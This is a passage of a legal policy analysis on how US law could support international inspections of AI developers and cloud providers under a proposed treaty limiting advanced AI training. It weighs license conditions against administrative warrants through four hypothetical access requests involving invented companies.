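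Article X of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* provides for challenge inspections. A majority of the agency's 15-member council could order one, and the country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 108 hours after the team arrives. The draft also lacks the Convention's allowance for constitutional limits on searches, so the United States would be in breach if an American judge refused a warrant. During the 24 hours, foreign officials could also search people and vehicles leaving the site, though a company's license could hardly authorize searches of its employees' own cars.

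Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires each country to create or empower an agency to deter banned research, and to pass whatever laws it needs to impose penalties. The article also lets the international agency place auditors inside high-risk organizations, but there it says only that governments "will assist". A country could therefore pass every penalty the article requires and still have no legal means of making a company admit an auditor.

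A longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), raises one constitutional question that also came up for chemical plants: the government's duty to compensate owners for property it takes. It raises this question about moving private chips into central facilities, not about admitting inspectors.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, goes further than the others on companies. In his example, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that they cannot secretly alter. A joint international secretariat would compare the records with other evidence and request managed access if something looked wrong. He does not say whether the law should use a license, a warrant procedure or something else.

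### Four requests for access

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, and inspectors want access to two invented companies. Fellgate AI develops frontier models and owns a data center with 100,000 chips. Ostler Cloud rents out computing power. The inspectors give 24 hours' notice, the usual notice under the Additional Protocol.

If Congress chose a license duty, both companies would hold federal licenses with terms like those in Part 75. If it chose the consent-and-warrant procedure, each company would have four hours to answer, and the government would then have 20 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors were due. Congress could also combine the two.

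| Request | Delay if the company refuses: license duty alone | Consent and warrant alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips at a declared data center | Until the regulator or a court forces the company to comply | None if a judge signs within 20 hours | None if a judge signs within 20 hours |
| Read training records at a developer's office | Same as above | None if a judge signs in time, but someone could delete files first | Same, but with the license also at risk |
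| Enter an undeclared site on a tip | No right of entry unless a licensee runs the site | Indefinite if the evidence is too weak | Indefinite if the evidence is too weak, but the government has less to prove |
| Examine a customer's work at a cloud provider | Until the provider complies, and longer if the customer can object | None if a judge signs in time and the warrant covers the customer's data | Same for the customer's data; the provider already owes usage records |

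### Counting chips

Whoever controls the building has to admit the inspectors. Fellgate owns its data center, so its license would be enough. If it rented space, the license would have to bind the landlord too, because a tenant cannot open parts of a building it does not control. The consent-and-warrant procedure is simpler here because the government may ask either the landlord or the tenant.

The inspectors could check a sample of the chips instead of all of them. If Fellgate had secretly removed 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors looked for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). A one-day warrant might be enough, though the check would take longer if the chips were hard to reach inside their servers.

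The count soon goes out of date, however, and Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to install their own cameras and jointly monitor what passes through the gates. A license duty can easily cover a permanent camera, as Part 75 already does for the IAEA's instruments, whereas a warrant is badly suited to one because the inspection must start and finish at stated times. A fishing case offers some support for using a license this way. According to Casemine, a federal appeals court in November 2025 upheld a Maine rule requiring lobster boats with federal permits to carry GPS trackers that run whenever the boat is in the water. The court treated the tracking as a reasonable search of a closely regulated industry, which AI may not be.

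The license method is weaker if Fellgate refuses entry, because the power to punish a refusal does not include the power to enter by force, as *Colonnade* showed. A regulator could seek an injunction or suspend Fellgate's license, but it might hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and banks use every day. A warrant lets officials enter whether or not the company cooperates.

Fellgate has little reason to hide much from inspectors who are counting its chips. It could cover screens and conceal how it connects its machines, as long as the inspectors could still read the serial numbers.

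### Reading training records

Here Fellgate itself must admit the inspectors, but entering the office helps them little unless an employee also logs in and finds the files. The law would need to require the company to produce records wherever it stores them.

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" that resembles Tarn Creek's uranium accounts. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check parts of it, and both sides see whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run. Fellgate's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 70 million of them, less than 3 percent of the total is unexplained. But if the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, the largest training run the draft treaty allows would take only about 700,000 chip-hours. The unexplained 2 million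 would be enough for nearly three such runs, so the records have to be very accurate.

Someone could alter or delete digital records within minutes, and even a prompt warrant gives the company a day's warning. The government therefore has a stronger case for entering without a warrant to inspect records than to inspect chips, which are harder to hide. Daley's tamper-evident records would reduce the problem, because a deletion would leave a trace. Congress could require such records without a license, as the 1998 act does for chemical companies.

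The Office of Rep. Whitesides says that a pending US bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI. The government could later share some of these figures with an international body.

Fellgate would want to withhold much, including its source code, failed experiments and plans for the next model. It could ask inspectors to read sensitive files on its premises without copying them, much as the NRC can keep a document where the IAEA can examine it.

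### Entering an undeclared site

Suppose a former employee tells the inspectors that Fellgate is running thousands of chips in a rented warehouse. A license duty could reach the warehouse if it covered all of a licensee's premises, as the NRC's rule on complementary access does. But if the tenant were an unlicensed company that Fellgate secretly controlled, the duty would not apply to the tenant, and proving the connection might take months.

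The government would then need consent or a warrant. It would have less to prove if Congress copied the 2006 act, which allows a warrant based on evidence of a faulty report, than if it copied the chemical rule for challenge inspections, which requires a criminal search warrant.

A tip from someone who has seen the chips is better evidence than the anonymous foreign source in Pell Harbor's case. The draft treaty would protect such people's identities, which might encourage them to come forward but would also give the judge less reason to believe them. Officials could support the tip with purchase records. If suppliers had delivered 10,000 new chips to Fellgate and it had declared only 8,000, the 2,000 undeclared chips would resemble Orrin Tube's missing tubes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' documents, satellite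 images and inspections to find hidden data centers. It also suggests that inspectors check the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms.

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose could help persuade American judges as well as ease diplomacy. A published rule such as "inspect every undeclared building that uses more than 20 megawatts for computing" might qualify as the neutral plan needed for an administrative warrant. Officials would have to apply the rule to everyone, and it would miss small sites. The chips in a cluster at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as one home charger for an electric car.

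If the evidence is too weak for either kind of warrant, the owner's refusal can keep inspectors out indefinitely. Even if a judge issues a warrant, the owner can withhold anything it does not cover. For example, a warrant to look for chips would not let inspectors read the tenant's business correspondence.

### Examining a customer's work in the cloud

Ostler would have to admit the inspectors, but the work belongs to a customer who may hold no license and may not know about the visit. The customer might be a drug company running simulations or a competitor of Fellgate's training a model.

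It is unclear how far the Constitution protects the customer. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of his account. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a long record of a person's movements, even though a phone company held the record. The Court heard *Chatrie v. United States* in April 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026), that case concerns warrants that make a technology company search all its users' location data.

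The *Miller* reasoning fits Ostler's own records of who rented its chips, how many and for how long. It fits a customer's unpublished model much less well, because the customer stored it with Ostler but did not give it to Ostler to use. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, also restricts when providers may give the government the contents of customers' files. Congress would have to write an inspection law that complies with that act or amend the act.

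Combining a license condition with a warrant works best here. Ostler's license could require it to report large customers and their chip use, and to warn customers in its contracts that it will do so. If the usage looked like a forbidden training run, the government could seek a warrant for the contents and let the customer object first, unless there were signs the customer would destroy evidence. The objection could take longer than the 24 hours, but in most cases inspectors would never need to see the contents.

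Inspection may still fail if the customer uses encryption. Some chips can process data in a form that the cloud provider cannot read, so Ostler could admit the inspectors, hand over everything it has and still be unable to show them what the customer is doing. A license could forbid Ostler to run very large encrypted jobs unless the customer agrees to some form of checking.

### Obstacles to relying on a license

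The most obvious obstacle is that no such license exists for AI labs. No AI regulator has powers like those the NRC already had when it wrote Part 75, and creating one could take years. But inspections could start before Congress created such a regulator. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court spoke of access as a condition of a permit, license or registration, so a federal filing duty like New York's might be enough to support a duty to admit inspectors. In the meantime, the six companies in the White House accord could agree by contract to admit international inspectors on the same terms as their auditors, though companies outside the accord could still refuse.

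A license also binds only those who hold one, and the operator of a secret data center would not apply. This is a strong reason not to rely on licenses alone, but a licensing law would still help catch such an operator. If running more than a certain number of chips without a license were an offense, the government would only have to show that the chips were there, not what the operator was using them for, which is far harder to establish from outside.

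Courts might decide that AI is not a closely regulated industry. On the law as it stands, they probably would, because *Patel* kept the category narrow and current rules for AI mostly require disclosure. Recent cases also show that a license does not settle the matter. In *Johnson v. Smith*, the Tenth Circuit (2024) considered a Kansas law that gave a dog kennel 30 minutes to make its premises available after an inspector arrived. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the business was closely regulated. It also revived the claim that the state had unlawfully made a waiver of Fourth Amendment rights a condition of the license, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* describes another case, in which a court rejected inspections of cannabis businesses because officers had too much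 discretion. (The foundation campaigns against such searches.)

The government could reply that *Dewey* allows a new and dangerous industry to qualify for warrantless inspection, and that a detailed licensing law would make AI look much more like mining than like hotels. That might persuade a court, but an inspection system shouldn't depend on that argument. It would be safer to provide for administrative warrants, which are available even for ordinary businesses.

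Another danger is that Congress might copy the research exclusions from the chemical and nuclear laws. Research is a small part of the work at a chemical plant, and inspectors can check production without seeing research data. At an AI lab, the training code, logs and test results could all count as research data, which would leave inspectors little to examine except the chips. Both exclusions make an exception for whatever the treaty requires, so negotiators could prevent the problem by listing the records that inspectors must see, as the draft treaty does.

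A precise list would make companies' fears about secrets more serious, and they could oppose the treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends that inspectors visit only the largest clusters. The draft treaty's requirement for copies of models is the hardest part to defend, because a thief who copied a model could use it at once, whereas a thief who stole a catalyst design would still need a factory. Inspectors could instead test the model on the company's own machines, and Congress could offer the compensation it gave chemical companies.

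The national security exclusion is the most serious obstacle, because a license or warrant can force a company to admit inspectors but cannot force the government to send them. The leading labs are the most likely to work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Daley points out that the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and military programs. If the government could exclude any site with some military work, a lab might escape inspection by taking a single defense contract.

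Excluding sites from inspection did less harm in the nuclear case than it would under an AI treaty, because the NPT let the United States keep its weapons and the inspections mainly reassured foreign companies that they were being treated equally. An AI treaty that limited American training runs would need inspections that could detect a violation, and China would probably exclude its best labs if the United States excluded its own.

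The best reply is to exclude particular work from inspection, rather than whole companies. The government could move secret projects to separate clusters and declare how many chips they contain. Inspectors could then watch the gates and count the chips without seeing what ran on them. Nobody outside the government would know what the excluded machines were used for, but capping their number would at least limit the size of a hidden training run. It is doubtful that military planners would accept even a chip count.

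### How a combined law could work

The 2006 act is a precedent for using both license conditions and warrants under one agreement, but it mostly applies them to different places. An AI law would do better to apply both to the same company. The license would require Fellgate to register its chips, keep records, accept cameras and admit inspectors. If Fellgate refused entry, the government could get a warrant on either of the two grounds in the 2006 act. The government could use the same procedure against a company with no license.

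The license is mainly valuable for the information it provides between visits. The government would know where the chips are, and inspectors would have records and camera footage to compare with what they see. When inspectors arrive, the license may add little beyond giving the company a stronger reason to cooperate. If the company refuses, the government still needs a warrant from a judge, but the information would help it write the affidavit.

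Congress would have to state clearly how the two duties fit together, which it did not do for nuclear licensees in 2006. An AI law could let Fellgate put its objections to a judge before it faces any penalty, and make refusal a breach of the license once the judge rejects them. This review would take some hours, but it would answer the main objection in *Patel* even if AI were not closely regulated. The law would also have to omit any equivalent of section 6712, or Fellgate could argue that the license duty was itself a forbidden waiver.
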